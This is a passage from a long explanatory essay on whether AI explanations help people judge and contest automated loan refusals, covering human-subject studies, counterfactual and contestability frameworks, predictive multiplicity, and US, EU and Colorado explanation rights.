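Professionals may read explanations more carefully than internet volunteers, who have little at stake. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reviews studies with clinicians. Of 34 studies that measured the effect on decisions, 23 reported better diagnostic performance. In one, accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9% with explanations based on examples. In another, on neurosurgical diagnosis, it rose from 82.5% to 88.5%, but the clinicians received AI assistance that included explanations, so the whole gain cannot be attributed to the explanations. In a third, emergency physicians did not change their diagnoses.

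The review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* reports less favourable results. Of 13 studies that measured how explanations affected performance, five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found that clinicians did worse than with an AI that gave no explanation. However, in two studies, clinicians trusted the AI less when it explained incorrect advice, which should make them less likely to follow that advice.

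Explanations are supposed to work this way, and at least one experiment suggests that they can improve decisions by doing so. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* describes a study that deliberately gave clinicians both correct and incorrect recommendations. Clinicians succeeded when they accepted a correct recommendation or rejected an incorrect one, and those who received explanations did better overall than those who didn't. But the review also lists this study among those that found signs of excessive reliance or related biases, so explanations can evidently improve decisions on average even if clinicians trust the system too much in some cases.

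### When explanations help

One condition for an explanation to help is that it gives people information they lack. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyses two earlier experiments. In one, people tried to detect deceptive text, and all three kinds of explanation reliably made them more accurate. In the other, people judged whether a text was positive or negative, and explanations hardly helped. The paper attributes the difference to how much the explanations added to what people could already see. Most readers can recognise a favourable review without highlighted words, but they may not know which words tend to indicate a fake one.

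Developers could therefore choose explanations by first testing people without any, finding out what they miss, and then explaining that. An experiment on house prices in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) gives some support to this idea. SHAP explanations alone tended to keep people's estimates close to the AI's, but a version designed to show what the AI and the person could each add did not increase this tendency.

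Explanations can also help if people can recognise the AI's mistakes. In Bansal and colleagues' experiment, explaining the AI's answer raised accuracy by 5% on the book reviews that the AI got wrong, although it lowered accuracy on the other two tasks. Most people could judge those book reviews correctly without help, so the AI's errors were probably easy to see. This may also be why explanations in the DARPA programme helped most when the AI was wrong, as Turek reported. Similarly, if a loan officer has a bank statement showing that the applicant paid on time, an explanation that cites missed payments would show the officer exactly where the network went wrong. Without the statement, the officer might just find the refusal more convincing.

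People may also need to find out whether they were right. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human—AI synergy*, reanalysed 74 studies that Vaccaro and colleagues had collected. The reanalysis compared people and AI working together with whichever did better alone. The table gives the difference in standard deviations, with 95% credible intervals in brackets. A negative number means working together was worse.

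| Studies | No feedback on answers | Feedback on answers |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) | 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) |
| With explanations | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) |

Berger and colleagues suggest that feedback lets people learn when the AI's reasons are a sign of good advice. The evidence is tentative, because only ten of the studies gave feedback, none assigned it at random, and the interval for the effect of feedback with explanations includes zero. Bansal and colleagues gave feedback after every answer and still found that explanations added no benefit beyond showing the AI's confidence. If feedback does matter, lending is a difficult case, because lenders get almost no feedback on their refusals.

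### The missing experiments on accountability

Nearly all these participants acted as operators or executors, which puts them on the actor's side, like DARPA's end users. The experiments therefore give good reason to doubt that an explanation will make a loan officer much more accurate. But they are only indirect evidence about an ombudsman, who has more time, a reason to be suspicious and the chance to ask the lender further questions. Those differences could make explanations more useful, or a plausible story could persuade the ombudsman as it did Spillner's participants.

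In 2017, Doshi-Velez and Kim imagined testing systems on a shared collection of lending discrimination cases, in which a system's outputs would have to help a lawyer reach a decision. Researchers could build a similar collection of loan complaints, put false credit entries into some of them, and measure how many of those entries an ombudsman's staff found with and without an explanation. They could also count how often the staff wrongly cleared the lender because its explanation sounded reasonable.

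## Whether an explanation lets a person overturn a wrong decision

Suppose the refused applicant never missed a payment, and a credit agency recorded both missed payments in error. The lender writes only that the applicant would have got the loan with an income of £45,000. That is accurate and easy to understand, and an applicant who acts on it may spend years trying to earn another £15,000. On a correct record, the score would have been:

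30 − (10 × 0) = 30

The pass mark is 25, so by its own rule the lender should already have granted the loan.

### Justification, recourse and contestation

In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) distinguish recourse (getting a better decision next time) and contestation (reversing a past decision) from justification. They use "justification" to mean whether it is defensible to use a model at all, for everyone it affects.

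Developers and institutions have to show that a model is reliable and fair, and members of the public are entitled to rely on experts to check this. When a person contests a decision, however, that person has to find the error. Contestation is also adversarial, whereas recourse depends on cooperation. An applicant seeking recourse accepts the refusal as correct and trusts the lender's advice. An applicant contesting the refusal suspects a mistake, and the lender may prefer that nobody finds it, because its discovery could lead to a loss of trust or a claim for damages.

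Huang and Grote call a decision contestable if the person it affects receives information that would support a demand to revoke it, which for them includes a demand for a review, a correction or a rerun. Under their definition, the information must be strong enough to trigger a review, but not necessarily to overturn the decision. A bank statement showing that a loan applicant paid on time could do both, while a suspicious-looking explanation might only lead the lender to look again.

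### The original argument for counterfactual explanations

The £45,000 example comes from *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017). The paper proposed judging explanations by whether they help the person affected by a decision to act, and argued that counterfactuals can do this without describing the model's internal logic.

They argue that a counterfactual helps a person contest a decision by narrowing down which data to check. A company may hold tens of thousands of items of data about someone, who would otherwise have to check them all without knowing which ones mattered. An applicant who learns that the lender refused the loan because of a low income can check whether the lender has the right income figure.

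This works if the counterfactual mentions the false entry. Here it mentions income, which the lender has right, so the applicant would check that figure, find nothing wrong and probably accept the refusal. "With no missed payments, you would have got the loan" is just as true, and would have sent the applicant to the credit record. Wachter and colleagues partly anticipated this by recommending that people get several different counterfactuals. But they left to future research which set is sufficient and how to measure which change is smallest. It isn't obvious whether £15,000 of income is a bigger change than two missed payments.

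"Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box" concedes that counterfactuals do not provide the statistical evidence needed to assess a model for bias, and may not be enough when people need to understand how a system works.

### Three meanings of a correct decision

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, object that Wachter and colleagues never showed under what conditions a challenge based on a counterfactual should succeed. To answer that question, they first define what makes a decision wrong. In lending, let y be 1 if the person would repay and 0 if not. The normatively correct decision about person i is simply:

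d*(i) = y

The lender cannot see y in advance and has to work from facts about the person, x, such as income and missed payments. Let p(x) be the true probability that someone with those facts repays, and let τ be a threshold that the lender sets according to how much risk it accepts, so that it lends only if the probability is above τ. The epistemically correct decision is:

d(x) = 1 if p(x) > τ, and otherwise 0

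The lender doesn't know p either. It has a model's estimate, p̂, and a record of the facts, x̃, which may contain mistakes. The actual decision is:

d̂(x̃) = 1 if p̂(x̃) > τ, and otherwise 0

Suppose the lender requires a probability of repayment above 80%. By the epistemic standard, someone with a 90% chance of repaying should get the loan. If they later lose their job and default, the decision to lend was epistemically correct but normatively incorrect. "Normatively correct" here means that the decision fits the lender's adopted principle of lending to people who will repay, not that it is morally right.

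Freiesleben and colleagues use these definitions to distinguish four levels of contestability.

| Level | What is wrong | Evidence that can establish it |
|---|---|---|
| Normative contestability | The decision misjudges whether this person would repay | Overruling evidence |
| Epistemic contestability | The decision differs from what this person's true facts warrant | Incorrect input values, or disagreement between equally good models |
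| Somewhere contestability | The model would make a wrong decision about some similar case | A counterfactual or an anchor that conflicts with a sound intuition |
| Somewhere inaccuracy | The model's estimate is off for some similar case | A LIME explanation that conflicts with a sound intuition |

Only the top two levels concern the decision the applicant wants to overturn.

### Why an odd explanation is weak evidence

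People often expect an explanation to reveal an error by contradicting common sense. Freiesleben and colleagues produced a good example from a dataset of 1,000 credit applicants. Their model, a large decision tree, rejected someone who asked to borrow 1,344 but would have accepted the same person if they had asked for 38 more. LIME also gave the amount requested a positive weight, which implies that asking for more money makes a borrower safer.

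This tree was a poor model. It got about 68% of the test cases right, while approving everybody would have got about 70% right. But Freiesleben and colleagues' argument applies to good models too. The applicant thinks intuitively that two nearly identical people should get the same decision. If that is right, a model that treats them differently must be wrong about one of them, but the difference doesn't show which one.

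Freiesleben and colleagues prove the point with an invented case. Each person has a single input, x, between 0 and 1, and repays with probability x. The lender requires a repayment probability above 0.5. Its model estimates this probability as 2x for inputs below 0.5 and 2 − 2x for the rest. For an applicant with an input of 0.2, they offer 0.25 as the nearby case in which the model would lend. But 0.25 gives an estimate of exactly 0.5, which isn't above the threshold, so the counterfactual needs a slightly higher input, such as 0.26.

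| Input | True probability | Model's estimate | Correct decision | Actual decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 | Refuse | Refuse |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | Refuse | Refuse |
| 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.52 | Refuse | Lend |

The person at 0.2 can rightly complain that the model treats a very similar person differently. But the mistake was approving the other person's loan, and the consistent policy would be to refuse both. To get the refusal overturned, the person at 0.2 would need a separate reason to think that the approval was correct.

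The result for LIME is even weaker. At an input of 0.6, the same model's estimate falls as the input rises, although the true probability rises. LIME would report this fall perfectly accurately, so a more faithful explanation would not help. The opposite trends show that the estimates are off, but the model still makes the correct decision, to lend, for every input within 0.1 of this person's.

Anchors, another method by the developers of LIME, looks for a rule that is nearly always enough to determine the model's decision in similar cases, such as "anyone with two missed payments is refused". Freiesleben and colleagues compare anchors with people's own beliefs about sufficient reasons, such as that large savings are enough to justify a loan. They again conclude that a conflict shows only that the model errs on some similar case, not necessarily this one. Their example depends on the person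 falling outside the sound rule, which covers inputs below 0.5, while the person has 0.55. If a sound rule covered the person and required the opposite decision, the decision would be wrong, but the person could show this from the rule and the decision alone, without the anchor.

Errors of this kind are more useful to developers than to refused applicants. A developer debugging the decision tree would want to know that it rewards people for asking for 38 more, whichever of the two decisions is wrong. But the error gives a refused applicant only a weak case for overturning the decision, because nearly every model makes mistakes about somebody.

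### Equally good models that disagree

Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that they think can warrant reversing a decision. One comes from what researchers call predictive multiplicity, where different models pass the same performance tests but decide some cases differently. Developers choose settings, often by convention, and a random seed, and other choices could usually have produced such a model.

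Suppose 100 equally good models assess the applicant, and 30 would lend while 70 would refuse. If lending is correct, 70 of them are wrong, and if refusing is correct, 30 are wrong. Either way, a lender that had drawn one of these models at random would have had at least a 30% chance of drawing one that is wrong about this applicant:

chance of a wrong decision ≥ the smaller of (share that lend, share that refuse)

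This lower bound can never exceed one half, and it describes the process of choosing a model rather than the individual refusal. A correct refusal is still correct however many other models disagree. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) makes the same distinction for medical diagnosis, where disagreement shows that a prediction could have been different, not that it is incorrect. A 30–70 split therefore looks like a good reason for a review but a poor reason for automatic reversal. If the models split evenly, the lender can hardly claim that its model justifies the refusal.

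In *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026) examined how often comparably accurate models disagree on COMPAS, a well-known dataset on reoffending. About 48% of people got a conflicting prediction from at least one of 500 decision trees, and the share rose to 52% when an algorithm found all of the more than two million comparably accurate trees. These figures count a person even if only one tree disagrees, so they don't show how evenly the trees were split. Frohnapfel and colleagues therefore recommend telling lenders and other users of a model how large the split is for each person, so that they can decide whether to rely on the model in that case.

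Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, found that similarly accurate models can agree about individuals much more than worst-case calculations suggest. When the models disagree, Singh and Castillo favour giving each prisoner the lowest risk score any model assigns. A lender that adopted this policy would approve anyone whom at least one good model approved, and would presumably have to accept more defaults.

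None of this would help the applicant with the false record. All 100 models might refuse someone with two missed payments, but they would all be using the same incorrect data. Freiesleben and colleagues explicitly assume that the input data are correct.

### Incorrect input values

For this applicant, the direct remedy is to correct the record and run the model again. Freiesleben and colleagues show that if the model is epistemically correct, and the person proves that their true details would have produced a different decision, then the actual decision was epistemically incorrect. A lender could dispute this only by casting doubt on the model it relies on. The applicant needs to have proof of payment, see the data the lender used and get the model rerun, but doesn't need an explanation of how the model works.

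The rerun is a counterfactual, since it shows that the score would have been 30 with no missed payments. This makes the disagreement with Wachter and colleagues smaller than it looks. Freiesleben and colleagues' negative result concerns counterfactuals combined with a general intuition that similar people deserve similar treatment. A counterfactual combined with proof that the altered facts are true is about the strongest evidence possible. Wachter and colleagues had inaccurate data in mind when they recommended counterfactuals for contesting decisions.

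### Neglected overruling evidence

Now suppose the applicant did miss both payments, but only because they were in hospital. The record and the score of 10 are both correct, but the applicant objects that the score ignores a relevant fact. Freiesleben and colleagues call additional facts "overruling evidence" if considering them would change the epistemically correct decision. Their example is the handwritten notes and earlier drafts that a student accused of cheating can produce.

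They argue that decisions should take account of all the available evidence, and offer a proof that more evidence never increases the expected number of normatively incorrect decisions, provided the models give true probabilities. The proof works for a threshold of one half but can fail for a stricter lender. Suppose a lender requires a probability above 80%, and everybody in some group has an 85% chance of repaying. It lends to them all and is wrong about 15%. New evidence then divides the group equally into people with a 95% chance and people with a 75% chance. The lender refuses the latter, although three quarters of them would have repaid:

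(5% + 75%) ÷ 2 = 40% wrong decisions

When lenders gather more data about everyone, they may wrongly refuse more people and still lose less money, because a default usually costs more than a missed customer. But an applicant they have already refused has little to lose by submitting evidence.

The lender has no model of how a hospital stay affects repayment, so the applicant must persuade someone that the stay matters, and the two sides end up negotiating.

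An explanation can help by telling people what they need to rebut. Huang and Grote imagine a hospital's model that rates a man at high risk of chronic fatigue. He learns that the rating would have been lower if he were not vegan. Vegan diets often contain less iron, and a lack of iron can cause fatigue. But he has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave patients with too much iron, so the usual pattern probably does not apply to him. Without this explanation, he would have had no particular reason to mention his condition. He also needed to know quite a lot of medicine to see that it was relevant.

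### Letting people question the model

Huang and Grote doubt that any single counterfactual will meet a person's needs, partly because the lender can disclose whichever one suits it. Counterfactuals that serve recourse also tend to be useless for contesting a decision, because recourse requires something the person can change, such as income, while evidence of discrimination usually concerns something they can't, such as race.

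They therefore propose letting people ask a model a limited number of their own "what if" questions. Freiesleben and colleagues also want people to be able to test alternative inputs.

Suppose the lender allows the applicant three queries. An applicant who has read the letter might naturally ask about income:

£35,000: 35 − 20 = 15, refuse

£40,000: 40 − 20 = 20, refuse

£45,000: 45 − 20 = 25, lend

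The applicant has used all three queries and learned only what was in the letter. A single query with the applicant's true details, an income of £30,000 and no missed payments, would have revealed more. The model would approve a loan on those details, so the lender must have used different data when it refused.

That strategy gets harder as the number of inputs grows, because nobody can fill in thousands of values from memory. Changing one recorded value at a time can also fail. With one missed payment instead of two, the score is 20 and the lender still refuses, so an applicant who tested the entries separately might conclude that neither mattered.

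Huang and Grote discuss a similar case, in which a bank refuses a mortgage because its record of the applicant's debts is wrong. They conclude that it is much easier and better for the bank to check its records with the applicant. The same is true of the loan, because the applicant could have disputed the two missed payments immediately if the lender had listed them. A query would then confirm that the correction changes the decision, but the applicant would still need the bank statements to prove that the payments arrived on time.

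Queries are more useful when the record is correct and the applicant suspects that the model uses something it should not, but even then a person may need many. Huang and Grote point out that a hiring model might reject a woman who is not white, and still reject her if only her race or only her sex were different, but accept a white man with the same qualifications. Somebody who tested race and sex separately would miss this. Testing every combination takes three queries for two characteristics and 31 for five, if each has only two possible values.

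Lenders have reasons to limit the number of queries, since outsiders could use unlimited queries to reconstruct a model or infer private information from it. Huang and Grote therefore adopt Vredenburgh's suggestion of giving people caseworkers to help them choose their questions. They compare a caseworker to a doctor who asks a patient with headaches about life changes the patient had not thought to mention. They accept that using caseworkers removes much of the appeal of counterfactuals as a cheap form of explanation, and leave open how much cost is tolerable.

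### The steps of a challenge

Diakopoulos (2026), in *Arguing with AI*, describes an idealised process of contestation in six steps. The table applies them to the loan.

| Step | In the loan case |
|---|---|
| Discovering the harm | The applicant learns of the refusal |
| Explanation | The applicant asks why, and learns that two missed payments lowered the score |
| Considering a challenge | The applicant compares this with their bank statements |
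| Making the challenge | The applicant sends the statements and asks for a new decision |
| Justification | The lender may defend the refusal, for instance by citing its lending policy |
| Resolution | An ombudsman decides whether the refusal stands |

Explanation comes in at the second step and supplies material for the next two, but it doesn't resolve the dispute. In Diakopoulos's account, the AI system provides both the explanation and the justification. A system can explain a decision, but if Johnson is right that an algorithm has no obligations, the lender has to justify it.

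The process also assumes that the applicant has the power to demand answers, which Diakopoulos considers the key condition. In *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026) studied 43 disputes and found that organisations often resisted by denying responsibility, playing down the harm, withholding information or delaying. The cases come from public sources, so they probably under-represent disputes settled privately with a letter and supporting documents.

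People in Idaho challenged cuts to their support under Medicaid, a public health insurance programme. The state claimed that its budgeting formula was a trade secret. The plaintiffs argued that by withholding an explanation, the state had denied them any meaningful opportunity to contest the cuts, and in 2017 they secured a court order to replace the system. But when Pi and colleagues wrote, fourteen years into the dispute, Idaho had still not fully replaced it.

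Winning an individual challenge may also leave the system unchanged. In Arkansas, an algorithm cut many people's hours of home care. The state made exceptions for individual plaintiffs and resisted wider changes before eventually abandoning the system. Our lender could likewise correct one applicant's record and keep using unreliable data from the same credit agency.

### Accepting the lender's standards

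Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately hold decision-makers to their own standards. They expect most disputes to end in negotiation rather than in court, and a lender that wants to lend to people who will repay should welcome proof that it has misjudged someone. By that standard, the applicant with the false record has a very strong argument, because the lender's own formula gives a score of 30.

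It does not help an applicant who did miss two payments but thinks 10 points is too much to deduct for each, or one who thinks the lender requires too high a probability of repayment. On this account, both refusals can be epistemically correct, because the lender sets the threshold and the data determine the probability. If past discrimination made some groups less able to repay, a model could predict their defaults accurately and still perpetuate the unfairness. Freiesleben and colleagues acknowledge this and leave such ethical objections to research on fairness.

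They also acknowledge that the two sides' interests often conflict, and that it is then unclear who should provide the evidence and who should mediate. A lender might find it cheaper to refuse a few good customers than to investigate complaints. An applicant could then have conclusive evidence by the lender's own standard and still not get the loan.

Diakopoulos allows for a broader challenge. In his loan example, a bank refuses an applicant whose debts are too high relative to their income, and justifies the refusal with its policy on responsible lending. The applicant can dispute the bank's figures or argue that a norm of fair lending should override the policy. To win the second argument, the applicant needs a standard that the bank did not write and a forum with the power to apply it.

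## What laws and public bodies require of those who must answer for AI

For credit decisions, some forums have power over the lender. What a refused applicant can demand through them depends on where the applicant lives, and as of December 2026 some of the most quoted rights have not taken effect.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a federal law from the 1970s, gives a lender 30 days after receiving a completed application to tell the applicant its decision. A lender that refuses credit must state its specific reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires those reasons to name the factors behind the refusal, not just say that the applicant missed the qualifying score or failed the lender's internal standards. The regulation's sample form includes reasons such as "delinquent past or present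 credit obligations".

From that phrase, the applicant with the false record would know to go straight to the credit agency. The applicant may get no other explanation, because the official commentary on Regulation B allows a lender to name a factor without describing how or why it counted against the applicant. Our lender could therefore keep the 10-point rule secret and never have to defend it. If the lender breaks the Act, the applicant can sue for actual damages and up to $10,000 in punitive damages, and regulators can also take action.

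A second law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, helps this applicant more. A lender that relied on a credit report must name the agency that supplied it. The applicant can then dispute the two entries, and the agency normally has 30 days to investigate and must correct or delete anything it cannot verify. This process does not require anyone to understand the lender's model, but a correction does not by itself oblige the lender to reconsider the application.

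In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, published guidance saying that a lender may not use an algorithm too complex for the lender to give specific and accurate reasons for denying credit. The bureau withdrew the guidance in May 2025, along with dozens of other documents. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B remain in force and contain no exception for complex models, so a court could still reach the same conclusion. But lenders can no longer rely on the guidance to know how the bureau will treat models they cannot explain.

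### Credit scores under the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that significantly affect someone. Where it allows such a decision, the person affected can usually insist on human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. They can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers argued for years about whether this amounted to a right to an explanation, because the regulation mentions an explanation of the decision only in a recital, an introductory passage that guides interpretation.

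They also disagreed about who owed the information when one company calculated a score and another acted on it. A bank had refused a loan to a person scored by SCHUFA, a German credit agency. If the bank alone had made a decision, it would have had to explain a calculation it had never seen, and the agency would not have had to explain its logic. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that calculating the score can itself be an automated decision. According to Górski's (2026) summary of the ruling in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, it is enough that the lender "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to make a contract.

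One of the Court's reasons was that the bank would not generally have the information. Under American law, by contrast, a lender that names the credit agency must also state that the agency did not make the decision and cannot give the reasons for it.

### The Dun & Bradstreet case

The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled most fully on what such an explanation must contain in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer, whom the judgment calls CK, a contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy enough. CK went to the data protection authority, which ordered the agency to explain the logic of the assessment. The agency challenged the order in court, claiming that trade secrecy excused it from telling her more than it already had.

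The agency had given CK only a score and a statement that certain socio-demographic data had "equal weighting". In October 2019 a federal court found that this did not let her understand how the agency had arrived at the score, and ruled that the agency had infringed the GDPR. The ruling became final, but the agency still gave her nothing more. CK asked the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcement, to make the agency comply. The city refused, saying that the agency had already done enough.

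CK then took the city to court, and the court appointed an expert to work out what the agency had to tell her. The expert said it had to disclose at least the personal data used, the mathematical formula, the value CK had received on each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The agency should also list the scores it had produced by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check its answer. The court had good reason to want a check, because the score that the agency had shown CK indicated very good credit, yet the actual assessment had treated her as unable to pay €10 a month.

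The Austrian court asked the Court of Justice how much of this the GDPR required. The Court of Justice answered in February 2025, more than five years after the ruling that CK was trying to enforce.

The Court confirmed that people have a right to an explanation of how an automated decision about them was made and of its result, mainly so that they can contest the decision. A company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data concisely and intelligibly. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this requirement, and the complexity of a system does not excuse the company from it. The Court added that the Austrian court might find it sufficient for the agency to tell CK the extent to which different data would have changed the result, which is in effect a counterfactual explanation.

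The lender's letter about an income of £45,000 would probably fail this test, because people must also be able to understand which of their personal data the decision used, and the letter leaves out the missed payments. The applicant could separately demand a copy of the data to check its accuracy. The copy would reveal the two false entries, and the explanation would show that they affected the decision.

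The word "actually" makes faithfulness a legal requirement. If the agency's real assessment of CK differed from the one it reported to her, it has to explain the difference. A clear and plausible account of a different calculation would not meet the requirement, which is a problem for any company that relies on a post hoc method without knowing how accurate it is.

The Court did not, however, give CK a right to see everything on the expert's list in order to verify the company's account herself. If a company believes the information contains trade secrets or other people's personal data, it must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. The Court ruled out Austria's general refusal of access whenever it would compromise a trade secret, because the interests must be weighed case by case. A judge may therefore see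 a formula that the applicant never does, and can check the company's account against it.

A company that infringes these rights faces claims for compensation and fines of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. CK's case shows that such powers may not produce a result. In 2019 she had a legal right, the support of a regulator and a final judgment, but the body responsible for enforcing the judgment accepted the explanation that the court had found inadequate.

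### Newer European rights

The GDPR's restrictions apply to solely automated decisions, so a lender could try to avoid them by having a loan officer approve each result. The EU's new Consumer Credit Directive makes this harder. Its Article 18(8) applies whenever the assessment of creditworthiness involves automated processing of personal data. The consumer can ask the lender for a clear and comprehensible explanation, including the logic and risks of the processing and its effects on the decision. They can also give their own point of view and request a review. The directive requires member states to apply national laws implementing it from 20 November 2026, and those laws set the penalties.

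Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions about them. It covers most of the systems in the Act's list of high-risk uses, which includes credit scoring. The right applies when a decision that relies on such a system has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation that used the system must explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. A person who gets no explanation can complain to a market surveillance authority, and member states set the penalties.

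Few people can rely on Article 86 yet. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports that an amending regulation came into force on 27 July 2026, days before the high-risk rules were due to apply. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the regulation moved the date for systems on the list from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Article 86 depends on a classification in the postponed rules, which makes it awkward to argue that the delay does not cover it, even though it is in a later chapter than the main high-risk rules.

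The delay may not matter much for our applicant. Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the right, and Górski concludes that the Consumer Credit Directive applies instead in credit scoring. The delay is more serious for someone seeking a job if a manager uses a ranking system but makes the final decision to reject them, because the GDPR's rules on solely automated decisions then do not apply.

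### Colorado's replacement law

Colorado's governor signed a law on 14 May 2026 that replaced the state's broader plan to regulate high-risk AI systems. The new law focuses on transparency, documentation and consumer rights where automated tools "materially influence" important decisions, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, unless a legal challenge by the AI company xAI delays it.

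The text of the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* covers lending, jobs, housing, insurance and several other fields. Within 30 days of an adverse decision, the organisation that used the tool must describe the decision and the tool's role in plain language. It must also explain how to request further information, such as the name of the tool and the types and sources of personal data it used. The lender could tell our applicant that an automated score contributed to the refusal and that some of the data came from a credit agency. The notice need not state which facts lowered the score, unless rules from the state's attorney general end up requiring it. (American lenders would owe their reasons under federal law anyway, and one notice can satisfy both laws if it contains everything that each requires.)

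The right to a review is stronger. The person can correct inaccurate data and, "to the extent commercially reasonable", have a human reconsider the decision. The reviewer must have the authority to overturn it, must look at the available primary evidence, and may not simply default to the tool's output. They must also have enough information to understand the main factors behind that output. So whoever reviews the refusal in our example would have to consider the bank statements and could not just confirm that the score was 10. The applicant can have the missed payments corrected but has no right to have the score corrected, because the law excludes predictions and scores.

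Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, and the law gives applicants no new right to sue. If a violation can be corrected, the organisation normally gets 60 days to correct it before the attorney general takes action. For the 2026–27 financial year, the legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the work, assuming it would need the equivalent of 0.4 of a full-time employee. Even a well-run office with that budget could investigate only a small share of the state's refused loans, job applications and insurance claims.

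| Rule | Who must explain | What they must explain | If they fail | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US federal credit law | The lender | The specific reasons for a refusal | Lawsuits by applicants and action by regulators | In force, without the 2022 guidance |
| GDPR | Whoever makes the automated decision, which can be a credit agency | The procedure and principles actually applied | Orders, fines and compensation | In force |
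| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | The lender | The logic, risks, significance and effects of the automated assessment | Penalties under national law | National rules due to apply since 20 November |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The organisation using the system | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Complaints and national penalties | High-risk rules postponed to December 2027 |
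| Colorado Senate Bill 26-189 | The organisation using the tool | The decision and the tool's role in it | Action by the attorney general | Due to start on 1 January 2027 |

### Owing an explanation without having the evidence

All but one of these rules place the duty mainly on the organisation that deals with the person, which is sensible because the person knows who refused them. But that organisation has often bought its model from someone else. Suppose our lender had licensed its score from a software company and knew only that applicants scoring below 25 were too risky. It could not explain why a missed payment lowers the score by 10 points, because it did not choose that number.

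Colorado requires the developer to give the lender the information it reasonably needs for its notices. The developer may withhold trade secrets if it tells the lender it is doing so. The lender must give the applicant details of the tool and its data only to the extent that the developer has supplied them, and it may withhold its own trade secrets. Both companies could therefore comply while the applicant learns hardly anything about the score.

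The same law is stricter about discrimination. In a lawsuit under the state's existing discrimination laws, a court must divide fault between developer and user according to each one's share in the violation. Contracts that make one company cover another company's liability for discrimination are generally void. This partly addresses the problem of many hands, since a lender generally cannot use its contract to make the software company pay for the lender's own discrimination. But it doesn't help applicants discover that they were discriminated against.

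The AI Act also relies on a chain of duties, which *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul, 2026) sets out in three layers. The company that provides a high-risk system must document the system's design, logic and performance. It must also tell the organisations that use the system how to interpret its outputs and oversee it. Those organisations then owe an explanation to the people affected. An error in the provider's documentation could lead an organisation to give those people a false explanation in good faith.

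The SCHUFA ruling avoids the problem by placing a duty on the company that calculates the score, and the Dun & Bradstreet ruling lets a court see what that company keeps secret. Neither ruling helps if the company doesn't understand its own model, which may well be the case with a neural network. The company would then have to use the methods that XAI researchers have developed, and lawyers disagree about whether those are good enough.

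### Whether technical methods satisfy these duties

In *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?* (2024), Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues derived requirements for explanations from several areas of European and German law, including data protection, product liability and the duties of company directors. They found that the properties an explanation needs differ between these areas, and that existing methods don't fully meet the requirements. The main weaknesses were in showing that an explanation is correct and how confident one can be in it. In *The explanation dialogues* (2025), State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues showed explanations to legal experts, who found them hard to understand and lacking information that people would need to use their rights under the GDPR.

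Górski thinks better methods would not solve the problem. XAI methods grew out of developers' need to find bugs and improve models, and banks that use interpretable models do so mainly for similar internal purposes. Passing the output on to a consumer produces what Górski calls "regulatory fiction", in which the bank complies on paper and the consumer learns nothing they can use. For example, a notice might report that income has a weight of 50% across all cases, although this applicant's credit history decided the outcome. In 2023 an Amsterdam appeal court nevertheless accepted such aggregate weights as sufficient. That decision came before the Dun & Bradstreet ruling, which requires an explanation of the person's own result.

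Górski's alternative is a legal justification that would set out the facts of the case and the relevant legal and contractual provisions, and connect them to the decision by an argument that the consumer and a supervisor can follow. Górski compares a bank that buys a credit score to a judge who hears an expert witness. Polish judges usually follow the expert, but they cannot justify a judgment merely by saying that an expert decided the question. Similarly, a bank should have to say why it accepted the score and why that led to a refusal.

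Official guidance on the GDPR, which Górski quotes, gives some support for this. It calls for companies to explain why they consider the categories of data pertinent and why the resulting profile is relevant to the decision. An applicant could use that passage to ask why missed payments count at all, but would find it harder to use it to ask why each one deducts 10 points.

Górski wants the justification in addition to a technical explanation. Without the technical explanation, a bank could write a persuasive defence of a refusal that its network made for some other reason. Górski suggests that language models could draft justifications from the details of a case and the output of XAI methods, with a layer of logical rules to guard against fabrication. But the rules would have to describe the scoring model correctly, which is difficult when the model is opaque. Under Dun & Bradstreet, a justification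 that misdescribes the procedure applied would fail, however good its legal reasoning.

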